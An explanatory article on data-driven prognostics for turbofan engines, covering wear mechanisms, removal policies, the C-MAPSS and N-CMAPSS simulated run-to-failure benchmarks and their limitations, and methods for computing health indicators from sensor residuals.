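# Data-driven prognostics for aircraft turbofan engines: detecting when degradation begins, and the safety case for automated health monitoring

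## How turbofan engines wear and how airlines decide when to remove them

Engine health monitoring is the practice of reading an aircraft engine's sensors, flight after flight, to judge its condition and plan its maintenance. Prognostics is the part of that work that estimates how many more flights the engine can make before it must be removed. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) puts engines at roughly half of airline maintenance spending and cites an estimate that scarce repair-shop capacity added $5.7 billion to airlines' engine costs in 2025. Removing an engine too early wastes flights it could have made, while removing it too late can strand or endanger the aircraft.

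### The modules

Most airliners use turbofan engines. A large fan at the front drives air backwards, and most of that air passes around the engine's core and out of the rear, producing most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where a low-pressure compressor and then a high-pressure compressor squeeze it. A combustor burns fuel in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through a high-pressure turbine and then a low-pressure turbine, which power the compressors and fan. In the layout used in the PHM Society's *2021 Data Challenge* (2021), a prognostics contest, the high-pressure turbine drives the high-pressure compressor through the core shaft, and the low-pressure turbine drives the low-pressure compressor and the fan through the fan shaft.

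The gas path is the route that air and gas take through all these modules. *A Forward Model for Route- and Season-Dependent High-Pressure Compressor Efficiency Deterioration* (Zhan, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) models an engine much like the CFM56-7B, the type on many Boeing 737s. A stage is a row of rotating blades paired with a row of fixed vanes, and this engine has one fan stage, three low-pressure and nine high-pressure compressor stages, and one high-pressure and four low-pressure turbine stages. It takes in 341 kilograms of air a second. About 54 of those kilograms go through the core, which compresses them to nearly 33 times the intake pressure.

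### How wear shows in the readings

Engineers describe the condition of a compressor or turbine with two numbers, efficiency and flow capacity. Efficiency compares the real machine with a loss-free one. For a compressor, it is the work the loss-free machine would need for a given pressure rise, divided by the work the real one needs. Flow capacity is the mass flow W through the machine, corrected for the temperature T and pressure p at its entry, and is usually written q = W√T/p. Mathioudakis, Alexiou and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Compressor and Turbine Faults in Gas Turbine Performance Diagnostics*, divide each number by its value in a healthy engine, so a value of 1 means no deterioration.

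Several processes push these numbers away from 1. Fouling occurs when particles smaller than about ten micrometres stick to the compressor blades, roughening them and narrowing the passages, mostly in the front stages. In Zhan and colleagues' model, this loss builds up quickly and then levels off, and washing the compressor recovers part of it. Sand and other hard particles erode the blades, and this damage lasts until a shop replaces the parts. Blades also rub against the casing around them, which widens the gap at their tips and lets gas leak past. NASA's *JT9D jet engine diagnostics program*, a study of an early large turbofan, traced one burst of this rubbing to flight loads during the aircraft's acceptance tests, before the airline began operating it. Slower wear continued for the rest of the engine's life.

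If dirt lowers the high-pressure compressor's efficiency from 85% to 83%, for example, the compressor needs about 2.4% more work for the same pressure rise, and the turbine on its shaft has to supply it. To hold thrust, the engine burns more fuel, so the gas is hotter when it enters and leaves the turbines. Fuel flow and exhaust gas temperature therefore rise gradually as an engine wears.

Shaft speeds also shift, and they are more informative because the direction of the shift depends on which component is worn. A compressor that has lost flow capacity must spin faster to pass the same air, whereas a worn high-pressure turbine delivers less power to the core shaft, so the shaft tends to slow down.

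Exhaust gas temperature has become the industry's standard health indicator because it adds up the efficiency losses along the whole gas path, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Exhaust Gas Temperature of Turbofan Engines* (2022). For the same reason, it does not identify which module is at fault. Diagnosing individual modules from sensor readings is hard in principle because, by Henry and colleagues' count, there are ten health parameters (efficiency and flow capacity for each of five rotating modules) but fewer independent measurements.

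The ratio of flow capacity loss to efficiency loss can help identify what has degraded a compressor. Mathioudakis and colleagues report simulations of one 15-stage compressor in which wider tip gaps reduced flow capacity and efficiency about equally, fouling reduced flow capacity about three times as much as efficiency, and erosion reduced it more than eight times as much. They warn against applying such ratios to other engines, and they found that many published values trace back to a single table based largely on its compilers' judgement.

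### Cracks and flawed metal

A crack barely changes the flow of gas through an engine until the part breaks. *Detectable Problems*, Giampaolo's chapter on gas turbine diagnosis, states that gas path analysis cannot detect cracks in combustors, vanes, blades or discs. Airlines can also monitor exhaust temperature for years without detecting defects from manufacture or handling. In *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International, S.A. Engines* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the replacement of certain seals, discs and shafts in CFM56 engines after a report of electrical arcing on them. Under the same title, the FAA required airlines to remove turbine seals from the newer LEAP-1A engine because of flaws that formed when the metal was melted.

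A monitor that uses only gas-path measurements can therefore cover gas-path deterioration at best. However accurate it becomes, it cannot replace the crack inspections and life limits that protect against a bursting disc.

### Two margins

If a compressor's pressure rise becomes too steep for the airflow, the air separates from the blades and the compressor stalls. The effect can range from a momentary loss of power to a complete loss of compression. Stall margin is the distance between the compressor's working point and the boundary where it stalls. Mathioudakis and colleagues note that fouling can move that boundary closer to the working point. Mechanical problems can also cause stalls. In a proposed rule for the LEAP-1A, the FAA attributed several aborted take-offs to stalls that began with vibration, and linked the vibration to a worn bearing housing.

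Exhaust gas temperature margin is the gap between the hottest exhaust temperature at take-off and the permitted limit. The trade journal Aircraft Commerce gives limits of 950, 965 and 975 °C for three thrust versions of the CFM56-5C, so an engine with the 950 °C limit that peaks at 900 °C has a margin of 50 °C. The margin is largest when the engine is new, and a shop visit can restore much of what is lost. In Aviation Week's *Engine MROs Seek Improved EGT Margins*, StandardAero, which sells these repairs, says that restoring the core brings the margin back to 70 to 80% of new-engine levels.

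The margin also depends on how much thrust the engine must produce. Aircraft Commerce's *CFM56-5A/-5B maintenance analysis & budget* describes how an airline can take an engine that has no margin left at the thrust an Airbus A321 needs, re-rate it in the control software, and keep flying it at lower thrust on the smaller A320 or A319. Re-rating extends the engine's remaining life without changing the hardware, so any estimate of flights remaining depends on an assumption about how the airline will use the engine.

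Airlines can measure exhaust temperature with a sensor, but not stall margin. In *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage*, Goebel, Qiu and colleagues (2007) call stall margin a "virtual" margin, which engineers must compute with a simulation of the engine. They also define failure as zero margin, a convention that much of prognostics has followed. An engine that has "failed" in this sense has reached a limit beyond which nobody should operate it, but it usually hasn't broken.

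Lost exhaust temperature margin, which airlines can measure, can serve as a proxy for lost compressor stall margin, which is hidden. After both engines of an A321 stalled in climb in December 2008, the FAA issued *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International, S. A. CFM56-5B Series Turbofan Engines* (2008), which required airlines to look up how much exhaust temperature margin each engine of the type had lost. If both engines on an aircraft had lost more than 80 °C, the airline had to inspect their high-pressure compressors.

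### Three ways to schedule a removal

The oldest policy is a fixed life limit. For discs, shafts and certain rotating seals, the manufacturer sets a maximum number of flight cycles (one cycle is one flight from take-off to landing), and the airline removes the part at that number, whatever its condition. The policy needs no sensors or case-by-case judgement, but it wastes a great deal of usable life because the limit must be low enough to keep the weakest part in the fleet from failing.

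In on-condition removal, airlines decide when to remove an engine from an inspection or a reading rather than a fixed schedule. Under the 2008 directive, for example, mechanics examined four compressor stages with a borescope, a small camera on a probe, and airlines had to remove any engine that did not pass. The FAA's replacement rule in the Federal Register (2010) dropped the inspection and lowered the threshold to 75 °C. For eight engine variants, airlines had to remove any engine beyond the threshold within 150 flights. For eleven others, a change of control software was enough. On-condition removal makes sense only if damage can be detected well before it becomes dangerous and airlines check often enough to catch it in time.

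Under a predictive policy, the airline estimates the flight at which an engine will reach its limit and schedules the removal in advance. This gives it time to find a spare engine and a shop slot, and Goebel and colleagues add that operators may reduce the load on a deteriorating engine to extend its life. Prediction also introduces a new kind of error. Removal at a fixed limit or threshold depends only on the engine's count or reading, but an estimate can be too late even when nothing in the current readings contradicts it.

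Prediction depends on first detecting and diagnosing a fault. *A Review on Gas Turbine Gas-Path Diagnostics* defines detection as establishing that an engine is behaving abnormally, isolation as finding the type and location of the fault, and identification as estimating its size. Engineers often group isolation and identification as diagnosis. Prognosis then estimates the time left. Henry and colleagues point out that research has concentrated on prognosis, but a maintenance crew responding to an alert also needs to know which module to open and whether the result can support an airworthiness decision. They cite a figure of about one in six for signalled faults in which mechanics find nothing wrong.

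Goebel and colleagues' method calculates an individual prognosis only after a diagnostic tool has flagged a fault. Before that, the best available figure is a fleet-wide statistic, such as a curve of the ages at which engines of that type have needed removal. If detection comes late, the estimate lags behind the damage, and a false alarm removes the benefit of having an individual estimate.

### One engine's life

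In a made-up example, an engine leaves the factory slightly different from others of the same model, because no two assemblies have identical clearances. It loses a little exhaust temperature margin in its first flights as the seals wear in, then deteriorates slowly until flight 6,000. During this period, called the healthy regime, the engine wears but has no growing fault. Dirt builds up, a wash removes some of it, and the exhaust temperature drifts upwards by amounts that are hard to distinguish from the effects of the weather. At flight 6,000 a part in the high-pressure turbine begins to deteriorate abnormally. That flight is the change point, or onset. The readings then drift faster, and at flight 6,400 the exhaust temperature margin reaches zero.

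Remaining useful life (RUL) is the number of flight cycles left before an engine reaches its limit. If an engine begins to degrade at flight 6,000 and reaches its limit at flight 6,400, its RUL at flight 6,100 is 300 cycles. An alarm at flight 6,050 would have a detection delay of 50 flights, and an alarm at flight 4,000 would be false because degradation had not yet begun.

Goebel and colleagues tracked the efficiency and flow capacity of a commercial turbofan and found them "milling around a stagnant operating point" over thousands of cycles, then changing distinctly soon after a fault began in a static part of the gas path. The simulated engines in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021) follow the same pattern by design, with initial wear, a slow linear decline, and then a steeper decline. The simulation records when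 the steeper decline begins, but on a real engine, engineers infer this afterwards, if at all.

### Learned models in brief

Most recent prognostic methods learn from data instead of relying on an explicit model of the engine. A learning algorithm uses training data to set the model's adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers hold back other records during training, ideally from different engines, to use as test data. The model's error on the test data indicates how well it will do on new cases.

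A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small amount, in the direction that reduces the error between the network's output and the known answer.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward, so its output for flight 300 can depend on earlier flights. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common version that uses learned gates to control how much of the summary to keep and how much new information to add at each step.

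An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then reproduce it. If developers train one only on healthy flights, a poor reproduction of a new flight suggests that it differs from the healthy ones.

*Predictive Modeling of High-Bypass Turbofan Engine Deterioration*, a small 2013 study by Brasco, Eklund and colleagues at General Electric, used data from airline service but no failure records. The team trained a network with a single hidden layer of five units to predict exhaust gas temperature from altitude, speed, outside temperature, fan speed and the amount of air bled from the engine. None of those inputs reflects wear, so the gap between actual and predicted temperature should grow as an engine deteriorates. It did grow, roughly in a straight line, though it occasionally dropped by a few degrees before climbing again. The team attributed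 the drops to maintenance, partly because an aircraft had been on the ground for more than five days, but they had no maintenance logs to confirm this.

### Why records of failure are rare

Those drops are the central difficulty in learning remaining life from data. To train a model on time-to-failure, developers need run-to-failure records, which are sensor histories that continue until an engine reaches its limit, but airlines work hard to keep engines from getting that far. *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* (Saxena, 2010) describes a paradox in which systems that run to failure often had no warning instruments, while continuously monitored systems are repaired before they fail, which removes the signs of the growing fault from the data. Even the fault histories in Goebel and colleagues' study of real engines end at the date of maintenance.

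Most operational histories give only a lower bound on how long an engine could have lasted. An engine removed in fair condition after 5,000 flights would have lasted longer, but nobody knows by how much. Statisticians call such a record censored, and Henry and colleagues observe that data from real fleets consist largely of censored records.

Failure data is even scarcer because manufacturers and operators hesitate to publish records that might have legal consequences. Some real records exist for other equipment. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) uses data from compressors, apparently units that supply cabin air, followed from entry into service to final removal. It omits the aircraft type and fleet size because of the data provider's confidentiality terms. Turbofan researchers have mostly used simulation instead, especially NASA's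 C-MAPSS engine model, which can simulate as many engine failures as they need.

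## How the simulated run-to-failure records are made

C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is NASA's computer model of a large airliner engine. Ramasso and Saxena, in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (2014), put it in the 90,000-pound thrust class, about the size used on a Boeing 777. The user sets a flight condition and the efficiency and flow capacity of each engine module, and the model calculates the engine's temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. The name also refers to the benchmark data that researchers generated with the model in 2008.

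The simulated engine does not degrade on its own, so whoever makes a run-to-failure record has to decide how far each module's efficiency and flow fall from one flight to the next. The benchmark makers used a short formula with random numbers in it. Anything a learning algorithm learns about degradation from these records therefore comes from that formula.

### One C-MAPSS engine, from first flight to failure

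Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, the 2008 paper behind the data, first ran the simulator over many combinations of flow and efficiency loss to map how every sensor responds. Each engine then starts with a small random loss, d, which stands for manufacturing differences and early wear and does not count as a fault. From there the efficiency e of the affected module falls at a growing rate. Arranged so that the growth term is zero at the start, the rule is:

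e(t) = 1 − d − [exp(a·tᵇ) − 1]

Here t is the number of flights, and a and b are random numbers that set how fast the damage accelerates, up to a limit. Flow capacity f(t) follows the same rule with its own d, a and b.

Saxena justifies the exponential curve by noting that well-known formulas for heat-driven ageing and crack growth have the same form. The curve keeps only the overall shape of these processes and leaves out the physics. Nobody fitted it to the wear of a particular engine type.

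The simulator turns each pair of efficiency and flow values into sensor readings, and also into operating margins, such as the distance to compressor stall. Each margin m is rescaled to equal 1 on a new engine and 0 at its limit. The health index H is the smallest of them:

H(t) = min[m_fan(t), m_HPC(t), m_HPT(t), m_EGT(t)]

The subscripts stand for the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine and the exhaust gas temperature. The record ends when H reaches zero. For example, if an engine has used 30% of its exhaust temperature margin but 90% of its compressor margin, H is 0.1, and the engine is close to failure even though most of its exhaust temperature margin remains.

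Saxena and colleagues added random noise at several stages to imitate manufacturing variation, unmodelled influences on wear and imprecise sensors. They kept only one snapshot of the readings per flight, reasoning that wear builds up slowly, so a sudden change within a flight is unlikely.

The snapshots come from six flight conditions, at altitudes from sea level to 42,000 feet and speeds from standstill to Mach 0.84. A sea-level condition cannot be cruise, although later researchers have described all six that way. Switching between conditions changes the readings so much that it hides the effect of the fault.

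### What the C-MAPSS files contain

The public benchmark has four subsets. Each training record runs to failure, while each test record stops earlier, and the task is to estimate how many flights remained. A contest at a 2008 conference used two further test sets with a shared training set.

| Data | Flight conditions | Degrading module | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 (sea level) | High-pressure compressor | 100 | 100 |
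| FD002 | 6 | High-pressure compressor | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 (sea level) | High-pressure compressor, fan | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | 6 | High-pressure compressor, fan | 249 | 248 |
| FD001–FD004 together | | | 709 | 707 |
| 2008 contest, test set | 6 | One fault type | 218 | 218 |
| 2008 contest, final set | 6 | One fault type | same 218 | 435 |

These counts follow Ramasso and Saxena. The readme file in NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) swaps the two FD004 figures.

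Each row of a file holds the engine number, flight number, three settings (altitude, speed and throttle) and 21 sensor channels. RDocumentation's *train_FD001*, which describes a copy of the data for the R programming language, lists the symbols.

| Kind of reading | Channels |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Fan inlet (T2), low-pressure compressor outlet (T24), high-pressure compressor outlet (T30), low-pressure turbine outlet (T50) |
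| Pressure | Fan inlet (P2), bypass duct (P15), high-pressure compressor outlet, total (P30) and static (Ps30), engine pressure ratio (epr) |
| Shaft speed | Fan (Nf), core (Nc), both again corrected for inlet temperature (NRf, NRc), demanded fan speed (Nf_dmd), demanded corrected fan speed (PCNfR_dmd) |
| Fuel and air | Fuel flow relative to Ps30 (phi), bypass ratio (BPR), burner fuel–air ratio (farB), bleed enthalpy (htBleed), coolant air to the two turbines (W31, W32) |

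The files leave out the health index and the underlying efficiency and flow values. The omission was deliberate, because contest entrants had to work with "no knowledge of the system being monitored" (PHM Society, 2016). The organisers also kept the true remaining lives secret and accepted one upload a day. NASA still withholds those values, and its data repository lists the contest files as unavailable for direct download.

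Of the 40 publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed in 2014, 22 used FD001, the easiest subset, while only two used FD003 and three used FD004. Much of the early evidence therefore concerns engines with one fault type in one flight condition.

### Does C-MAPSS have a change point?

To test whether a monitor detects the start of degradation, a researcher needs to know when degradation started. C-MAPSS does not label that point, and its makers' descriptions disagree on whether the records contain one.

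According to NASA's readme, each engine runs normally at the start of its record and develops a fault at some unspecified later flight. Taken literally, this means each record has a healthy period followed by a change point.

In the 2008 paper, Saxena and colleagues instead describe flow and efficiency declining exponentially from a randomly chosen initial deterioration. The decline represents "an otherwise unspecified fault". Their summary mentions no healthy period or random starting time. In Saxena's 2010 account, however, the data show wear from ordinary use and "not necessarily" any particular fault.

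*Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*, the paper on the successor dataset, objects that the onset of degradation in C-MAPSS does not depend on how the engine has flown. A model therefore cannot predict the onset from earlier flights and can learn only how the fault develops. This criticism assumes that an onset exists. *A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2021) quotes it to support a stronger claim, that C-MAPSS sampled only engines that were already degraded, but the quoted sentence doesn't establish that.

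The shape of the curve explains some of the confusion. Suppose an engine has b = 1.5 and its exponent a·tᵇ reaches 3 at failure. It has 2.4% of its final damage a quarter of the way through its life, 10% halfway through, and 32% three quarters of the way through. The same formula applies throughout, but when the record is plotted with noise it looks flat and then bends, and most people would say that a fault began near the bend. With less noise, the bend would seem to come earlier.

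The 2008 paper and Saxena's 2010 account deserve the most weight because they explain how the team produced the numbers. In both, the loss grows exponentially on top of the initial wear, and neither mentions growth starting at a later flight. This suggests that the damage grows from the first flight and that noise hides it during the period the readme calls "normal". That is an inference, because the files do not include the efficiency and flow curves that would confirm or refute it. In August 2025, a notice in NASA's *C-MAPSS Aircraft Engine Simulator Data* stated that the simulator was unavailable for download.

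Researchers who wanted the onset labelled have done it themselves. Ramasso and Saxena found several publications that divided the flights into normal degradation, a "knee", accelerated degradation and failure, and another that set the boundaries differently. A detector that scores well against such labels agrees with whoever chose them, but it may not have found a true change point. In the non-public data that the notice accompanies, NASA's researchers injected the fault at a known time, so those data would allow a proper test.

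### N-CMAPSS: recorded flights and a labelled onset

The successor, N-CMAPSS, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, NASA Ames and elsewhere, uses the same engine model but replaces the six fixed conditions with flights recorded on a real airliner. The simulator takes the altitude, speed, throttle setting and fan inlet temperature from each flight and computes 14 sensor readings for every second.

All the recorded flights come from one aircraft, Tail 687. They consist of 18 short flights (one to three hours), 149 medium ones (three to five hours) and 185 long ones, and each simulated engine flies only one of these classes. One short-haul engine makes 76 flights before it fails, so if the simulation used only the short flights, it repeated each one about four times on average. The conditions are real, but less varied than one might expect from the number of simulated flights.

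Wear again means a loss L of efficiency or flow capacity in one or more modules. It begins with a random amount L₀ between 0 and 0.01 and grows in a straight line while the engine is healthy:

L(t) = L₀ + 0.001·t, up to the onset tₛ

The onset depends on how hard the engine has worked. The makers assume that each module can absorb only a certain amount of energy before it starts to fail, and they add up the power P that it has produced or consumed:

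E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ P(s) ds

The onset tₛ is the moment when E passes the module's limit. The simulation draws that limit at random from a bell curve to represent differences in material between engines. Engines on long flights reach the limit in fewer flights. In the DS02 subset, the test engine on long flights reaches its onset at flight 19, the one on medium flights at 24 and the one on short flights at 36. A model could therefore learn from an engine's history roughly when to expect the onset, but never exactly, because it is not given the limit.

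After the onset, the damage follows an exponential much like the one in C-MAPSS:

L(τ) = L(tₛ) + [exp(a·τᵇ) − 1] + ξ

Here τ is the number of flights since the onset, a lies between 0.001 and 0.003, and b lies between 1.4 and 1.6. The noise term ξ has a standard deviation of 0.001 for efficiency and 0.002 for flow. The printed formula must be incomplete, because with a = 0.002 and b = 1.5 a module would lose 103% of its efficiency in 50 flights. The makers must have applied a scaling factor that they did not state, but the shape of the curve is still informative.

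Because b is greater than 1, the exponential's growth rate starts at zero, so the curve has no jump or kink at onset. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) avoids the scaling problem by dividing each curve by its final value. It uses the resulting curves to set the RUL cap, a ceiling on the remaining life that models are trained to predict. For the shortest-lived engine in subset DS04, which fails 52 flights after onset, the caps imply that the first 5% of the abnormal damage takes nine flights and the first 10% takes 14. A detector that needs 10% of the damage would therefore raise its alarm 14 flights after onset, which is two weeks late on an aircraft that flies once a day.

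An engine's record ends when its health index reaches zero or when it has made more than 100 flights. The index is again the smallest of four margins, here the stall margins of the fan and both compressors and the margin on the temperature behind the high-pressure turbine. The simulator computes them at one reference condition (20,000 feet, Mach 0.7, full throttle), so the weather and the route don't affect the result.

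The full dataset has 128 engines and seven failure modes, which differ in the modules that degrade.

| Subset | Engines | Degrading modules | Fewest flights from onset to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS01 | 10 | High-pressure turbine | 46 |
| DS02 | 9 | High-pressure turbine, alone or with low-pressure turbine | 41 |
| DS03 | 15 | Both turbines | 41 |
| DS04 | 10 | Fan | 52 |
| DS05 | 10 | High-pressure compressor | 46 |
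| DS06 | 10 | Both compressors | 50 |
| DS07 | 10 | Low-pressure turbine | 47 |
| DS08 | 54 | All five rotating modules | 40 (file a), 33 (file c) |

The last column comes from Cheng and Miao, who could not open one of the DS08 files, DS08d.

### How far the onset label can be trusted

Every reading in N-CMAPSS has a health-state label, which is 1 while the engine is healthy and changes at tₛ. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) also lists the onset and final flight of each engine in DS02.

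| Engine | Role | Onset (flight) | Last flight | Flights from onset to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Training | 17 | 75 | 58 |
| 5 | Training | 17 | 89 | 72 |
| 10 | Training | 17 | 82 | 65 |
| 16 | Training | 16 | 63 | 47 |
| 18 | Training | 17 | 71 | 54 |
| 20 | Training | 17 | 66 | 49 |
| 11 | Test | 19 | 59 | 40 |
| 14 | Test | 36 | 76 | 40 |
| 15 | Test | 24 | 67 | 43 |

All six training engines begin to fail at flight 16 or 17. A model that ignored the sensors and counted flights would look excellent on the training data but raise a false alarm 19 flights early on engine 14. The test engines are a useful check because they differ from the training engines, and engines 14 and 15 also make shorter, lower flights than any training engine. However, there are only three test engines.

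An airline would never have the health-state label, so a model that receives it as an input is solving an easier problem than the real one. *PHM Society Data Challenge 2021* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest whose organisers took 100 engines from the dataset and withheld the efficiency and flow values, but left the health state in the files. Solís-Martín and colleagues, who came third, list the health state among their network's 20 input variables, so the network was given the onset when it estimated remaining life. Cheng and Miao exclude the label and every other hidden quantity from their models' inputs.

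### What the simulations leave out

The simulated engines in N-CMAPSS age too fast, as the dataset's creators acknowledge. Real engines last thousands of flights, but the 99 engines in the nine files that Cheng and Miao used average only 75 flights each, or 7,473 in total. Fast ageing makes each flight's change larger and easier to see. It also leaves few healthy flights. A DS02 training engine is healthy for about a fifth to a quarter of its record, whereas a real engine is healthy for most of its life. A monitor that raised one false alarm every thousand healthy flights might therefore raise none on these data, yet give an airline a false alarm every week.

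N-CMAPSS also omits take-off, because its records cover only the part of each flight above 10,000 feet. Exhaust gas temperature margin is measured at take-off, so researchers cannot compute it from these records in the usual way.

The makers had no real data on sensor noise, so they added random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 65 decibels, or about 1/1,800 of the signal, in line with published figures for modern engines. The simulated sensors never drift, stick, drop out or get replaced. On a real engine, a drifting temperature probe can look like a worn turbine, and a model can't learn the difference from either benchmark.

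The records contain no sudden failures because the simulator can represent only faults that change a module's efficiency or flow, and the damage formula makes those faults grow smoothly. This leaves out cracked discs, failing bearings and bird strikes. The N-CMAPSS paper suggests adding vibration sensors and detectors for metal particles in the oil to widen the range of faults.

Even for gas-path wear, the chosen curves are open to question. In the model by Zhan and colleagues, losses from fouling level off, whereas in N-CMAPSS healthy wear continues in a straight line. This disagreement concerns only normal wear, since fouling is not a growing fault, but a detector has to pick out growing faults against that wear.

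The most important omission for an airline is maintenance. N-CMAPSS does not simulate washes or repairs, and relies on its noise term to let an engine's health improve slightly from time to time. Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the engine maker Safran, criticise both benchmarks in *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*. They call the C-MAPSS degradation pattern unrealistic, and object that N-CMAPSS engines degrade quickly and never receive maintenance.

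Their replacement uses a different engine simulator and contains more than 500 simulated histories of up to 2,000 time steps. Each module wears at a slow, normal or fast rate, which can change along the way. Every 200 to 500 steps, a maintenance event restores 60 to 80% of the lost health. PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) also included maintenance, asking entrants to predict the number of flights left until a compressor wash, a compressor shop visit and a turbine shop visit. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues find that the challenge data represent degradation more accurately but include only a handful of examples.

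Their own engines degrade at a changing rate but never move from a healthy regime into a fault. N-CMAPSS is still the most useful of these public datasets for measuring detection delay against a known onset, even though its engines have no shop visits.

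## Turning sensor readings into a measure of health

An airline doesn't have a simulator's hidden health values, so it has to compute a health indicator, a number that represents the engine's condition, from the sensor readings. This is difficult because those readings mostly reflect how and where the engine is flying.

Cottrell, Gaubert and colleagues (2009), in *Fault prediction in aircraft engines using Self-Organizing Maps*, examined 91 real engines over 500 to 800 flights each. Exhaust gas temperature rose almost linearly with the temperature of the incoming air. When they plotted the raw readings of five engines together, each engine's readings formed a separate cluster, so a difference between two engines' readings does not necessarily mean that either engine is worn.

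*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* tracks surge margin, a close equivalent of stall margin, in cabin-air compressors. In these compressors, changes in operating condition move the margin about as much as thousands of flight hours of wear do. Engineers can therefore learn almost nothing about health from a single reading unless they also know the operating condition in which it was recorded.

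### Condition normalisation

The standard remedy, condition normalisation, extends the idea behind General Electric's exhaust temperature study to every sensor. A model trained on healthy flights predicts each reading from altitude, speed and throttle, and engineers subtract the prediction from the actual value to get the residual.

Suppose a healthy engine's exhaust temperature at a certain take-off thrust is 820 °C plus 3 °C for every degree of outside temperature. On a 30 °C day, the expected temperature is 910 °C. The sensor reads 912 °C, so the residual, the difference between the measured and expected values, is +2 °C. Two thousand flights later, on a 5 °C day, the expected temperature is 835 °C but the sensor reads 850 °C, a residual of +15 °C. The raw reading has fallen by 62 °C, but the residual has risen by 13 °C because the engine has deteriorated. If the residuals of healthy flights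 have a standard deviation (their typical scatter) of 4 °C, dividing the two residuals by 4 °C gives 0.5 and 3.75. Scaling the residuals for pressures and shaft speeds in the same way lets engineers compare them with those for temperature.

Cottrell and colleagues predicted each reading with a linear formula that had 13 variables for the flight conditions and a constant for each engine. Such a formula can remove only the linear effects of conditions that the aircraft records. Because it is fitted to all of an engine's flights, the engine's constant also includes the effect of any wear that was present throughout, so that wear doesn't appear in the residuals.

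The method also depends on knowing which flights were healthy. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, trained a small neural network to predict each of the 21 C-MAPSS channels from the three operating settings, and counted the first 85% of every record as healthy. But on the example C-MAPSS damage curve from earlier, half of the final damage has already occurred by then. Henry and colleagues avoid this by fitting their correction to the first fifth of each engine's flights. As they acknowledge, an engine's total life is unknown until it ends, so an airline would have to use a fixed number of early flights instead.

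Plain subtraction works only if a fault shifts a reading by the same amount in every operating condition, but a worn engine might run 15 °C hotter than a clean one at full thrust and only 8 °C hotter in cruise. In *An Adaptive Model-Based Framework for Prognostics of Gas Path Faults*, Alozie, Li and colleagues (2019) use an engine model to estimate how a worn engine's response to a change of operating condition differs from a clean engine's, and then convert every deviation to one baseline condition.

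Normalisation can matter more than the choice of detector. In *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019), autoencoders performed poorly on raw readings, possibly because the flight conditions varied so much. When the input was residuals instead, every type of neural network tested detected faults with nearly 100% accuracy.

### Matching the readings to an engine model

Normalisation leaves one residual per sensor per flight, and engineers have three main ways of combining them. The physical way, gas-path analysis, works back from the residuals to the efficiency and flow capacity of each module. Engineers simulate a small loss in each of these health parameters and record how every sensor responds. The responses fill a matrix G, and for small changes

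Δz = G·Δx

where Δx lists the changes in the health parameters and Δz lists the residuals. Solving for Δx gives the engine's condition. Because the true relationship is curved, Alozie and colleagues put the solution into an engine model, compare the model's readings with the real ones, and repeat until the two agree.

When there are fewer sensors than health parameters, the solution is not unique. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues have seven sensors for ten parameters, so under the linear equation, at least three independent patterns of change in the engine leave every reading the same. Alozie and colleagues address this by assuming that only certain modules are faulty. They solve the equations for each candidate combination of faulty modules and score it as 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the average mismatch between the predicted and measured deviations. They take the combination with the highest score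 as the diagnosis.

Goebel and colleagues tried a similar approach on real engines. They simulated the readings for many pairs of efficiency and flow values in each module, then searched for the pair whose readings best matched those from each flight. On an engine with a faulty low-pressure turbine, the readings simulated for that turbine matched the real ones better than those simulated for the high-pressure turbine. When the team plotted efficiency against flow, engines with the same fault also moved in the same direction, so the direction could help identify a fault.

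An engine's history can also make up for missing sensors. A Kalman filter carries forward an estimate of the engine's health and corrects it with each new set of readings. In Leyli-Abadi and colleagues' simulations, such a filter had an average percentage error of 15%, against 14% for a recurrent network and 17% for a network that used data from one flight at a time. The filter had an unusual advantage because its engine model was the simulator that generated the data. Even so, its estimates drifted over time and it handled maintenance poorly.

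### Measuring the distance from healthy behaviour

The statistical approach needs no engine model. It describes how residuals vary together on healthy flights and measures how far a new flight lies from that pattern. *A Methodology for the Diagnostic of Aircraft Engine Based on Indicators Aggregation* (2014) suggests treating the residuals as a joint bell curve, for which the natural measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

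D = √(rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r)

Here r is the list of residuals, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances on healthy flights. T-squared, a common alarm statistic, is the square of such a distance.

Suppose the residuals for exhaust temperature and fuel flow each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are +2, the Mahalanobis distance D is 2.1, which is not very unusual. If one is +2 and the other −2, D is 6.3. A separate limit on each sensor would give the same result in both cases, but D is much larger in the second because the residuals have moved in opposite directions.

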